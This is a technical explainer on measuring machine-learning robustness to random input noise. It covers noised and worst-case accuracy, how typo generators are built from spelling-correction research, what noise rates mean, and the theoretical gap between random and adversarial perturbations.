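# Testing the robustness of models with random input noise

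## What a random-noise test measures

Random-noise testing measures how well a machine-learning model handles imperfect input. The tester takes a test set of inputs with known answers, changes each input at random according to a fixed rule, and counts how often the model still answers correctly. For a text model, the rule might replace a letter in one word out of ten with an adjacent one on the keyboard. For a model that classifies photographs, it might add a small random number to the brightness of every pixel.

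Test sets tend to be cleaner than the inputs a model receives in use, which may contain typing errors, camera shake or traffic noise. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the US Department of Defense, warns that a good score on unseen test data does not fully characterise a model, because many models lose considerable accuracy when an image is slightly blurred or a recording has background noise.

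The model stays fixed during the test. Engineers also add noise to inputs during training to improve a model, which is a separate practice. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add noise only to the test data, after the network has been trained.

### The definition

Write f for the model, so that f(x) is its answer to an input x. Write D for the data distribution, the source of pairs (x, y) of an input and its right answer. The noise distribution, N(x' | x), gives for each input x the probability of every changed version x'. The symbol 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E stands for an average. Then:

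clean accuracy: A(0) = E of 1[f(x) = y], over (x, y) from D

noised accuracy: A(N) = E of 1[f(x') = y], over (x, y) from D and x' from N(x' | x)

The right answer y in the second line is still the answer to the original x, a point that causes trouble further on.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines essentially the same quantity for image classifiers, under the name "corruption robustness". The weights in its formula approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. The benchmark, however, gives fifteen corruption types equal weight, which is a convenient choice of N rather than one based on measured frequencies.

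Nearly everything that matters about the test is in N, and the word "typos" does not specify it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) has an unusually exact rule. The program draws a number of typos from a binomial distribution, picks that many tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads), and in each one replaces a single character with a keyboard neighbour or a doubled letter. It never deletes a letter or swaps two. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a test on law exam questions, uses deletions, swaps and keyboard slips in equal shares, at a rate of one typo every four, three or two words. Both count as typo tests, but readers can infer little about one from a score on the other. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a paper on a software library of text changes, complains that research groups across the field each write their own version of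 the noise, so scores under the same label may come from different edits.

### Drops, repairs and consistency

Most reports give the drop in accuracy, not the accuracy with noise. The absolute drop is A(0) − A(N), in percentage points, where A(0) is the accuracy without noise and A(N) is the accuracy with noise. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by A(0). Falls from 80% to 76% and from 40% to 36% are both absolute drops of 4 points, but the relative drops are 5% and 10%.

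The relative drop is a poor measure for single questions. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compared the score on each original question with the average score over several reworded or mistyped variants. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a relative drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%, so a few improvements can dominate an average. If the model got the original wrong and some variants right, the formula divides by zero, and earlier studies left such questions out. These problems mostly disappear when the drop is calculated over a whole test set, because clean accuracy is rarely near zero.

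Can noise really turn a wrong answer into a right one? It does so regularly. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model wrongly answered yes. With a capital at the start and the question mark removed, it correctly answered no. Let b be the share of cases in which the noise breaks a right answer, and r the share in which it repairs a wrong one. Then

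A(N) = A(0) − b + r

and noised accuracy exceeds clean accuracy whenever r is larger than b. For small amounts of noise the two can be close: Levene and Harris expect the error under very slight noise to fluctuate around the clean error and not always to sit above it.

The equation also shows that the net drop can be small even when many answers change. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" for "there", changed around fifty answers on each tested model but left accuracy almost the same, because the breaks and repairs cancelled out.

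Such changes lower consistency, which is the probability that f(x') = f(x), whether or not the answer is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich define consistency and noised accuracy as separate quantities. Measuring consistency doesn't require knowing the right answers, but a model that replies "B" to every multiple-choice question is perfectly consistent and nearly useless. Inconsistency is at least b + r, and usually somewhat more, since a model can also move from one wrong answer to another.

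Per-input robustness narrows the view to a single input. For a given x, it is the probability under the noise that the model's answer stays correct; call it q(x). Averaging q(x) over the data gives back the noised accuracy, so the average throws away exactly the information about which inputs are fragile. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, illustrate what is lost with two inputs. Around the first, the model is right on 99% of nearby points, and around the second on only 1%. An attacker can defeat both, but for the second almost any random change will do. (Their own formula measures agreement with the model's original prediction, so an input that the model gets wrong in a stable way counts as robust.)

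Each of these numbers is measured at a single noise rate, which sets how much of an input the noise changes. Repeating the test at several rates and plotting performance against the rate gives a robustness curve. Brown and colleagues recommend the curve because it can show that a model with lower error on clean data deteriorates quickly as noise increases and falls behind a model that started slightly worse. They would prefer the second model. Performance does not always fall at every step. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, some of the three small OpenAI models did not get steadily worse as typos became denser, but with 100 questions, chance alone can move a score by several points and may explain the irregular results.

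### The worst case

A stricter test asks whether the model survives every change that the noise could produce. Let B(x) be the set of allowed changes, meaning all versions x' to which N gives some probability. Worst-case accuracy is

W = E of [the minimum of 1[f(x') = y] over all x' in B(x)], over (x, y) from D

An input scores 1 if the model is right on every member of B(x), and 0 otherwise. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for typos. The formula in Hendrycks and Dietterich places the minimum outside the average. Read literally, it gives the model's accuracy under the single change that does the most damage across the whole test set, which is a less strict test than using the worst change for each input.

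Worst-case accuracy can never exceed noised accuracy over the same changes. If the model is right on every member of B(x), the worst-case score for x and q(x) are both 1. If it fails on any member, the worst-case score is 0, and q(x) is at least 0. The worst-case score is therefore at most q(x) for each input, and averaging over inputs gives W ≤ A(N). Clean accuracy can be higher or lower than A(N), because it depends on only one version of each input, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

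Suppose a sentence has 20 possible typos, all equally likely, and the model answers correctly with 19 of them. Its per-input robustness is 95%, but its worst-case score is 0. A tester who draws one typo at random has a 5% chance of finding the failure. Ten independent draws raise that chance to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), and it takes 59 draws to reach 95%. Testing each of the 20 typos once would find the failure with certainty.

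If a test set consists entirely of such sentences, noised accuracy is 95% and worst-case accuracy is 0%. In a second test set, the model is right on 95 out of 100 sentences whatever the typo, and wrong on the other five whatever the typo. Noised accuracy is again 95%, but worst-case accuracy is also 95%. Noised accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a model that fails under a small share of the typos in every sentence from one that fails under every typo in a few sentences.

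Checking every item on the list quickly becomes infeasible. If a sentence has 20 words, each word has ten possible typos, and any combination may occur, there are 11^20 versions, or roughly 7 × 10^20. Jones and colleagues can compute exact worst-case accuracy only because their system first maps words and their typos onto a small set of codes. Other researchers usually use a heuristic to search for a damaging change. The accuracy left after such a search is an upper bound on W, possibly a loose one, because the search may miss a failure.

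An intermediate measure is often called worst case as well. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, scores a model on the worst of a given set of altered versions of each question. With ten random draws of the 20-typo sentence, the expected score on such a test would be 60%, between the 95% and the 0. The expected score falls as the number of draws rises, so the result means little unless the number of versions is reported with it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) aims for the same middle ground in training by asking for robustness to most changes rather than all.

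### When the noise changes the right answer

Noised accuracy marks f(x') against the correct answer to x. This assumes label preservation, meaning that the noise doesn't change the correct answer. The assumption is mostly safe for light noise on ordinary prose, but random edits can change a question's meaning. One mistyped letter turns "Is a goat a mammal?" into "Is a boat a mammal?", and the correct answer changes from yes to no. A changed digit in an arithmetic problem is worse, because nothing in the text indicates an error. If "15 apples" becomes "16 apples", the test marks a model wrong for solving the altered problem correctly, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a careless mistake.

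One precaution is to keep noise away from places where it would change the meaning of the input. Levene and Harris add noise to numerical measurements but not to categories such as a patient's gender, since changing a category "will completely alter the meaning of the data item". *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* adds typos only to the wording of each problem and leaves the markers for the answer format unchanged. In programming tasks, it changes the description of what the code should do but not the code. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* restricts this kind of test to tasks such as classification and question answering, because for long free-form text it is hard to say how the ideal output should change with the input.

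Other researchers check the altered inputs afterwards. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) describes a manual check of three kinds of word-level change likely to alter meaning, including deletion and negation. The researchers corrected labels and discarded sentences that no longer made sense until they had 200 usable samples per dataset. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) mainly used a language model for the check, while three human experts labelled a smaller sample of the riskier changes. A change passed if it kept the expected answer the same and removed no information needed for that answer. They report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

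In Tran's study, a language model judged that only 74% of word-level edits kept the meaning. This does not conflict with the 99.8% from Romanou and colleagues, because a sentence can change in meaning and still have the same right answer, and a noise test requires only that the right answer stay the same. Tran's corpus has just six input texts, so the 74% is best read as a demonstration that preservation of meaning can be measured. The 99.8% covers every type of change that Romanou and colleagues studied, including harmless ones such as extra blank lines, so the share for typos alone could be lower.

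### Lost information and lost skill

Even if the right answer still holds after noise is added, a drop in accuracy can have two causes, and only one of them is a flaw in the model.

The noise may destroy information. Jones and colleagues point out that "at" and "aunt" can both turn into "aut". Someone who sees "aut" without helpful context cannot know which word the writer meant, and can only guess the more common one. If "at" were nine times as common as "aunt" and equally prone to this typo, even the best reader would be right only 90% of the time. Alternatively, the information may still be there and the model fails to use it, as when a person easily reads a misspelled question that the model gets wrong.

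Imagining an ideal reader who knows D and N perfectly, and always gives the most probable answer given the text, makes the split exact. Noise can never raise this reader's expected accuracy, because anyone with the original text could add the noise themselves, so the noised copy contains nothing new. Suppose the ideal reader scores 98% on clean text and 94% on noised text, while a model scores 90% and 78%. Four points of the model's 12-point drop match the ideal reader's drop. The other eight are the increase in the gap between the model and the ideal reader, from 8 points to 16. For an actual model, this second part can be negative, so its accuracy can be higher on noised text than on clean text even though noise adds no information.

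As the noise grows, lost information becomes the main reason scores fall. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024) bases its method on this loss. It garbles each character of a passage with probability p, leaves the question and answer options readable, and plots the score against p. The model must then reconstruct what it can of the passage and choose an answer from incomplete evidence, neither of which the clean test requires. When every character is garbled, even an ideal reader has only the question and options to go on, so a low score at that end of the curve is not evidence that the model is fragile.

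Nobody has the ideal reader's score for a real test set, so in practice deciding how much of a drop is due to the model depends on checks like the one in *Brittlebench*. If nearly all of the altered questions still contain what is needed to answer them, most of the drop is due to the model. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost roughly 2% when they put typos into MMLU, a large set of exam questions. By that reasoning, the loss is mostly a failure of reading. However, they ran each model only once per question. A language model can give different answers to the same text on different runs, and a single run is not enough to separate that variation from the effect of the noise.

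### The question the score answers

Noised accuracy, A(N), is the share of future questions the model will answer correctly if those questions resemble D and the errors in them follow N. Someone deciding whether to release a model to the public needs this number to know how many more wrong answers misspellings will cause. A finite test only estimates A(N), with an error that depends on how many inputs and draws the tester used.

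A random-noise test does not show whether a harmful typo exists, or how easily someone looking for one could find it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that sort short utterances into decisions, reports results for both random and chosen typos. Random typos and a mixture of noise types lowered the accuracy of one model, Jev, by between 0.7 and 2.2 points on average. A few chosen typos flipped decisions that another model, Laya, had made with confidence. The audit did not attack Jev, so its results do not show the gap between random and worst-case performance within one model, but Jev's small average loss does not rule out the same weakness. Brown and colleagues ask evaluators to report performance under both random and worst-case changes, even where they expect no attacker.

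The score also doesn't carry over to other kinds of errors. Brown and colleagues use the example of speech recognition, where a tester can add random noise to a recording or have a person repeat the phrase in a room with real background noise. Adding artificial noise is cheaper, and most tests do that, but it is often hard to tell which real conditions a given amount of it corresponds to. The same difficulty arises with text when a program generates the typos.

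## How random typos are generated, from 1964 to now

Programs that add typos to text grew out of work on automatic spelling correction, which began in the 1960s. To correct misspellings, researchers had to find out which errors people make and how often. Typo generators still rely on the categories they drew up.

*A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (Damerau, 1964) described a program that looked up each word in a dictionary. If the word was missing, the program assumed that it contained at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter, or two adjacent letters in the wrong order. It then searched the dictionary again for an entry that differed from the word by one such error. In a test on garbled text, it identified the right word for more than 95% of these errors.

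The four operations are now called substitution, deletion, insertion and transposition. Each name describes what happened to the correct word, so "th" for "the" is a deletion and "teh" is a transposition. *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992), a survey of the field, reports Damerau's finding that about 80% of misspelled words contained exactly one of these errors. The share depends on the kind of writing. Kukich cites a study of scientific databases in which only 6% of the misspellings had more than one error, and a study of handwritten school essays in which 31% did. A generator that makes one change per word therefore imitates most misspellings, but it misses those with more than one error, which made up almost a third of the misspellings in the essays.

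### The noisy channel

Damerau's method finds possible corrections but doesn't say which is most likely. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, added probabilities. They borrowed the idea of a noisy channel from speech recognition: the typist knows the right word, but "some noise is added on the way to the keyboard". Their program chooses the correction c that maximises

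Pr(c) × Pr(t | c)

where t is the typo, Pr(c) is how common the word c is, and Pr(t | c) is the probability that someone who means c types t.

Pr(t | c) is a noise distribution N(x' | x), where x is the intended word and x' is the typed word. Brill and Moore, two Microsoft researchers who later refined the model, give the example of a typist who intends to write "the" and is very likely to type "the", fairly likely to type "teh", and extremely unlikely to type "hippopotamus". A spelling corrector uses the distribution to infer the intended word from a typo, while a robustness tester starts with a known word and draws a typo at random.

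Kernighan and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting. For a deletion, they divided the number of times typists dropped a letter after a given letter by the number of times the pair occurred. The pair "ct" occurred about 470,000 times in their newswire text, and typists dropped the "t" about 55 times, so "actress" becomes "acress" with a probability of roughly 0.012%. For "across" to become "acress", the typist must type "e" instead of "o", which happened about 93 times in 10 million, or 0.0009%. Both errors involve a single letter, but the first is about 13 times as likely.

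They had no list of typos with known corrections to count from, so they began by treating all errors as equally likely. They ran the program over 44 million words from the Associated Press, counted the errors implied by its own corrections, and repeated the process with the new counts. Any systematic mistakes in the program's guesses could therefore end up in the counts. In their textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point to published lists of human misspellings as another source.

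On 332 typos with two possible corrections each, the program's choice matched the majority of three human judges 87% of the time. Agreement fell to 77% when the program used only word frequency, without the error probabilities from the counts. Those probabilities could not have helped if all typos were equally likely, so the ten-point difference is evidence that real typos are far from uniform.

The formula for Pr(t | c) covers single errors but not the chance that the word is typed correctly, which a generator also needs. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simpler model, proposed by Mays and colleagues at IBM in 1991, that includes it. The typist writes the intended word correctly with probability α, and the remaining 1 − α is spread evenly over the alternatives. If α is 0.95 and a word has five alternatives, each alternative has a probability of 1%. Mays and colleagues considered only alternatives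 that were dictionary words, because they wanted to catch errors such as "thew" for "the". Adding non-words to the list makes their model a usable typo generator.

### Building a generator

A more detailed generator needs rules for how many errors to make, which words to change, where in the word to make the change, which operation to apply, and which new letter to use. Data on human errors exist for each of these choices, but they rarely support a single answer.

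Human error rates vary by a factor of more than 200. *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) found about 500 typos per million words of newswire, or 0.05%. Kukich reports 5 to 6% in typed conversations between deaf telephone users, and Jurafsky and Martin give 10 to 15% for web queries. Testers often use higher rates than these. The law-exam test described earlier has a typo in every second word at its densest setting. At a high rate, testers need fewer questions to see the effect of noise, but they are then measuring performance on text that few people would send.

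There is also no settled way to choose which words get typos. In the scientific databases, only 9.2% of misspellings were three or four letters long, while in the typed conversations, more than 63% of errors were in words of two to four letters. The simplest rule for placing a typo within a word gives every letter the same chance, so 20% of the typos in five-letter words fall on the first letter. The studies in Kukich's survey found that between 1.4% and 15% of errors were in the first letter.

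A generator may choose among Damerau's four operations (insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition) with equal probability. Kukich cites Grudin's study of typists copying magazine articles, in which most of the experts' errors were insertions from hitting two keys at once, while most of the novices' errors were substitutions. The right mixture of operations therefore depends on who is typing.

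The new letter in a substitution can be any of the other 25 letters, or only a neighbour on the keyboard. In Grudin's data, neighbours accounted for 58% of substitutions. By contrast, of the 636 substitutions for a correct "a" in the newswire counts of Kernighan and colleagues, 388 were "e" and only 13 were one of the nearby keys q, w, s, z and x. Copying from a printed page mostly produces slips of the finger, whereas people composing their own text also make mistakes like "seperate". Substituting only neighbouring keys imitates the slips but never generates "seperate".

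Once the choices are fixed, the probability of any single typo follows by multiplication:

N(x' | x) = p × P(operation) × P(position) × P(new letter)

Here p is the chance that the word receives a typo, and the last factor applies only to substitutions and insertions. If several routes lead to the same x', their probabilities add up. Take the word "cat", with p = 10%, four equally likely operations, and equally likely positions and letters:

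| Result | How it arises | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | no typo | 1 − 0.1 | 90% |
| act | transposition, one of two pairs | 0.1 × 1/4 × 1/2 | 1.25% |
| at | deletion, one of three letters | 0.1 × 1/4 × 1/3 | 0.83% |
| cst | substitution, one of three positions and 25 letters | 0.1 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/25 | 0.033% |
| caat | insertion, one of four gaps and 26 letters, by two routes | 2 × 0.1 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/26 | 0.048% |

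If substitutions use only the five keys near "a", "cst" becomes five times as likely, at 0.17%, and "cut" becomes impossible, because "u" is not one of those keys. The replacement rule determines which changes are allowed, so it affects worst-case accuracy as well as noised accuracy.

"A random typo" can also mean a uniform draw from the list of all possible single edits, which gives a very different mix of errors. "Cat" has 184 possible edits: 3 deletions, 2 transpositions, 75 substitutions and 104 insertions. A uniform draw is an insertion or a substitution 97% of the time and a deletion less than 2%. The probability that "cat" becomes "at" falls from 0.83% to 0.05%. In the scientific databases, 34% of all errors were omissions, so choosing the operation first is more realistic.

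### What a 5% noise rate means

The noise rate looks like the simplest setting, but the same percentage can describe very different amounts of damage.

One method gives every character an independent chance p of an error. A word of n letters then escapes with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 5%, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error, and a ten-letter word has a 40% chance. Putting errors into 10% of five-letter words requires a character rate of about 2.1%. Kukich approximates this conversion by assuming five-letter words and multiplying the character rate by five, so one error per hundred characters becomes roughly one per twenty words. This is close at low rates (the exact figure here is 4.9%) but overestimates word errors at high ones. At a character rate of 20%, it gives an error in every five-letter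 word, when the true share is 67%.

Adding errors per character also gives some words more than one error. At a rate of 5% per character, a tenth of the affected five-letter words and just over a fifth of the affected ten-letter words have two or more errors. These shares are within the range that Kukich reports for people. At 20%, they rise to 39% and 70%, well above the share in even the handwritten essays.

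Another method changes a fixed share of the words and makes one error in each. Long and short words are then equally likely to get a typo, and no word gets two. A text's word count also determines its number of errors, so a 20-word question with typos in 10% of its words always has exactly two. If each word instead has an independent 10% chance of a typo, the average is still two, but 12% of the questions have none and 13% have four or more. The questions without typos reduce the measured drop in performance, while those with many can increase it if a model handles two typos well but not four.

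*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* applies the typo rate to tokens. Its binomial draw is mathematically the same as giving each token that contains a letter an independent chance p of a typo. The options for replacing the letter "a" are "q", "w", "s", "z", "x" and "aa". The paper lists "aa" as a kind of replacement, but it is an insertion in Damerau's terms.

Tokens are an awkward unit, because common words usually form a single token and rare words often break into several. A word in three tokens has three chances of being hit. The table shows how likely a word is to change under each method at a nominal rate of 5%, assuming that the two shorter words are single tokens and the longest splits into three:

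| Rate applies to | 3-letter word | 5-letter word | 10-letter word |
|---|---|---|---|
| each character | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| each token | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| each word | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The token method also makes it harder to compare models. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same rate can produce more typos for one model than for another, even on the same questions. Testers can avoid this problem by generating the noisy text once and giving it to every model.

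### What the noise may touch

Most generators also need rules about what to leave alone, and these rules can matter as much as the rate.

Numbers have the clearest need for protection from random typos, because a changed digit leaves no visible error. Google's spelling corrector, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, likewise never alters numbers, punctuation or single-letter words. The retokenization recipe changes only letters, so it leaves digits unchanged, but it can still turn "seven" into "sevwn".

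Typos in names can make the answer key invalid, because a changed name may refer to someone else and a model can't always recover the original from context. Leaving names alone avoids this problem, but people make many of their mistakes in names. Kukich cites an experiment in which ten Dutch speakers wrote down 123 recorded surnames, and 38% of the spellings were wrong. A test without misspelled names is therefore easier for a model than actual use.

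Adding noise only to the question, and not to the instructions, has two advantages. It matches products in which a developer writes the instructions once and users type the questions. It also prevents typos in the instructions from distorting the score. In the retokenization study's multiple-choice test, any reply that doesn't begin with A, B, C or D counts as wrong. A typo in the sentence that asks for a single letter could lead a model to give the right answer in another form, which would look like a failure to understand the question. The tester then needs to base the noise rate on the question alone. If a prompt has 200 words of instructions and a 50-word question, 10% of the whole prompt is 25 typos, and placing them all in the question would damage half of its words.

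Some testers may want to reject any typo that forms a real word. In the "cat" example, "act" and "at" make up 21% of all typos, not counting other real words like "bat" or "chat". Short words can turn into many more real words than long words can. Kukich reports Peterson's calculation that only about 0.5% of the single-letter errors possible in a 350,000-word list produce another word on the list. The estimate rises to almost 16% when each word is weighted by how often people use it.

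Rejecting real-word errors makes the noise less likely to change the correct answer, but it also excludes many of the errors people make. In the school essays, 40% of the misspellings were real words. Many of them involved more than a slip of one letter, such as "he" for "her" or "my self" for "myself", and a generator that alters only letters inside words would miss some of these even if it allowed real words. These errors are also the hardest to notice because a dictionary check can't find them. It is better to allow them and then check whether the original answer is still correct, as Romanou and colleagues did with their altered questions.

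It is easy to forget spaces when designing a typo generator. In Kukich's own collection of typed conversations, 13% of the non-word errors were words run together, like "ofthe", and 2% were words split in two. Damerau's operations can produce both if the program treats the space as a character, because deleting a space joins two words and inserting one splits a word. A generator that first picks a word and then a letter inside it cannot join two words.

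This research has paid less attention to capital letters. Kernighan and colleagues evaluated only lower-case words that the spelling checker rejected, which excluded capitalised names and all capitalisation errors. Yet case changes can affect a language model's answers. A capital letter and a missing question mark together reversed Llama 2's answer about derivatives. Testers usually do best to report case changes separately, because these leave the spelling intact and a combined score would not show which kind of change did the harm.

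### A formal definition of small changes

In *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to put all such rules into one definition with three parts. The probability distribution P gives the chance of choosing each position in the text. The density d is the share of characters that change. The diversity D lists the permitted replacements for each character, such as its neighbours on the keyboard.

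Their algorithm multiplies d by the length of the text and rounds down to get the number of changes. It then draws a position from P, draws again if that character has already changed, and picks a replacement uniformly at random from D. It repeats this until it has made that many changes. Because of the rounding, a text of fewer than 20 characters receives no noise at a density of 5%.

Every operation in this scheme is a replacement. Deleting a letter means replacing it with an empty character, and inserting one means replacing "a" with "ab" or "ba", for example. Transposition doesn't fit because it changes two positions together. Ma and colleagues say it would need a specially designed distribution. Without one, "teh" for "the" counts as two changed characters, although Damerau would count it as one error.

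The scheme also covers images. In the usual test for image models, every pixel value may change by up to a small amount ε. In the terms of Ma and colleagues, this test has a density of 1, and the permitted replacements for a pixel value x run from x − ε to x + ε.

They applied the scheme to three small language models from 2018 and 2019, so the scores are history, but they show how much each setting matters. The scores are F1 scores, which combine a classifier's false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1. With keyboard typos at random positions, BERT's score at judging film reviews fell from 0.86 to 0.79 at a density of 5% and to 0.50 at 20%. RoBERTa had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its score fell from 0.87 to 0.72 and then 0.36. With two possible answers for BERT and three for RoBERTa, both were close to guessing at the higher density. ALBERT, which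 sorted products into four categories, still scored 0.81. (The test sets appear to keep one clean copy of each text for every ten noisy ones, which would make the drops look slightly smaller than they were.)

With the same density of keyboard typos, ALBERT scored 0.88 when the typos were clustered in the middle of the text and 0.81 when they were spread evenly. Clustered typos damage fewer words, which probably explains most of the gap.

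Ma and colleagues call a model robust if its output stays acceptable for every version of a text that the rules allow. P doesn't affect this worst-case requirement as long as every position has some chance of being chosen. Their experiment instead measures average performance on ten random versions of each text, which P does affect. So the three settings describe a noise distribution well, but a good score in the experiment doesn't establish robustness as they define it.

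### What could replace the size of Gaussian noise

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still lacks a measure of how far a changed text is from the original. Gaussian noise provides one for images. A program adds a random number to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Halving σ halves the typical distance between the noisy image and the original. Two noisy images at the same distance from the original are equally likely, so a single number describes both how large a change is and how probable it is.

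The obvious measure of noise in text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts a transposition as one step. Dividing the distance by the length of the text gives roughly the share of characters changed, which makes short and long texts comparable. Unlike σ, this share can't be made arbitrarily small. In a 30-character question, the smallest possible change is 3.3%.

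Typos at the same edit distance can also have very different effects. Changing "elephant" to "elephsnt" and changing "goat" to "boat" each take one edit, but only the second is likely to change an answer. Typos at the same distance also differ in how likely they are. By Kernighan and colleagues' counts, "actress" turns into "acress" about 560 times as often as "access" does, although both are one edit away.

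Weighting the edits partly solves that last problem. Kukich describes algorithms that give some edits less weight than others, for example when they substitute letters that sound alike or are close together on the keyboard. A tester could go further and define the size of a typo t for an intended word c as −log Pr(t | c), so that rarer typos count as larger. This restores the link between size and probability that Gaussian noise has. However, the measure still reflects how unusual an error is for a typist, which need not match how much the error disturbs a model or whether it changes the meaning.

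A language model can receive different inputs even when the edit distance between two prompts is zero. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* tested this by splitting the same prompt into tokens in different ways, for instance "probable" as one token or as "prob" and "able". The model, a small open one named OLMo-2 7B, always chose its most probable next token, so its output involved no randomness. The different splits still led to different programs, and on some coding problems only an unusual split produced a correct one. Typos made the results vary more than new splits did, which, according to the paper, suggests that much of a typo's effect comes from the altered text itself. A typo can change both the text and how it is split into tokens, but edit distance measures only the change in the text.

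The share of characters changed is the closest practical equivalent of σ, but it is a loose one. ALBERT's scores differed by seven points at the same share, depending on where the errors fell. Also reporting the share of words changed would capture part of that difference. Both figures are easy to compute from the noisy text, whatever unit the generator used for its rate.

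## Random noise against worst-case noise, 2014 to 2020

Images have a natural measure of noise size, which text lacks, but the size of the noise poorly predicts how much it harms a model. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that they had searched for and found changes to photographs that were too faint for a person to notice but made a neural network misclassify them. Random noise had to be far larger to do the same damage. Researchers call an image with such a deliberately chosen change an adversarial example.

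The same network could therefore look very robust or very fragile, depending on how the tester picked the changes. Over the next six years, researchers worked out how far apart the two results should be and whether a random-noise test contains any information about the worst case.

### The distance to the nearest error

A digital image is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel value, and a change to the image is another such list. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, used this length to define two kinds of robustness for a classifier with two possible answers:

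adversarial robustness at x: the length of the shortest change that switches the answer

robustness to random noise at x: the greatest length at which a change in a random direction switches the answer with probability at most ε

The tester sets the tolerance ε, for example to 1%. Both quantities are then averaged over the data. A switch counts even if the original answer was wrong, so the definitions concern consistency rather than accuracy. They also reverse the usual procedure, because the tester fixes the failure rate and measures how much noise it takes to reach it.

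Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with square images that each contain one line. Images with a vertical line are slightly brighter, by an amount a in every pixel, and images with a horizontal line are darker by a. A classifier that adds up all the pixels gets every image right without detecting the direction of the line. To switch its answer for a vertical line, an attacker darkens each of the d pixels by a, which lowers the sum by d × a. Random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so noise of typical size s in each pixel changes the sum by only about s√d. The noise must therefore reach s = a√d, which is √d times the attacker's change to each pixel.

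The same gap appears for any linear classifier, which computes f(x) = w·x + b from a list of weights w and answers according to the sign of the result. Its decision boundary, where the answer switches, is flat. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length D = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A random change of length η is mostly parallel to the boundary, and that part doesn't affect the answer. In d dimensions, the change has d components at right angles to each other, one of which can be chosen to lie along the shortest path to the boundary. The squares of the components add up to η², and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages η²/d. The change therefore moves the image only about η/√d towards the boundary or away from it, so η must be about D√d to cover the distance D.

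At a tolerance of 1%, somewhat less noise is enough. In high dimensions, the noise component toward the boundary follows a bell curve, which exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. This gives η = D√d / 2.33, or about 0.43 D√d. Fawzi and colleagues prove that η/D lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d at this tolerance.

They also measured both distances on two tasks, after scaling every image to length 1:

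| Task | Classifier | Test error | Shortest change found | Random noise tolerated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4 or 5 | linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Handwritten 4 or 5 | cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Airplane or car | linear | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Airplane or car | cubic | 15% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

Each digit image has 784 pixel values and each photograph has 3,072, so 0.43√d predicts 12 for the digits and 24 for the photographs. The linear classifiers matched both predictions, and the cubic classifiers, whose boundaries are curved, came close. The linear classifiers tolerated random noise with a norm almost as large as the image's. For the photographs, that is more than twice the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other class (0.39).

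High dimension explains the ratio between the two distances, but it doesn't by itself make the shorter one tiny. Fawzi and colleagues attribute very small distances to classifiers that are too simple for their task. In a four-pixel version of the line images, a quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so an attacker needs a change of length 0.71 to fool it, however small a is.

### Other kinds of noise

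Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to several kinds of noise, from sparse noise that hits a few pixels hard to dense noise that changes every pixel a little. For a linear classifier with typical weights, random noise must still be about √d times as large as the shortest harmful change. (The sparsest noise adds a factor that grows slowly with d.)

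The √d gap depends on the classifier adding up small contributions from many pixels. If a classifier looks at only one pixel, and the noise changes every pixel by up to some maximum, the gap disappears, because only one entry of the noise matters and no other entries can cancel its effect.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Franceschi and colleagues assumed that, near each image, the boundary fits between two parallel flat surfaces that are close together. Almost the same bounds then hold. They tested this on VGG-19, a large image network of the time, with 200 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Their formula contains one constant, which they had fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With the same constant, the formula accurately predicted how much noise of each kind VGG-19 could tolerate.

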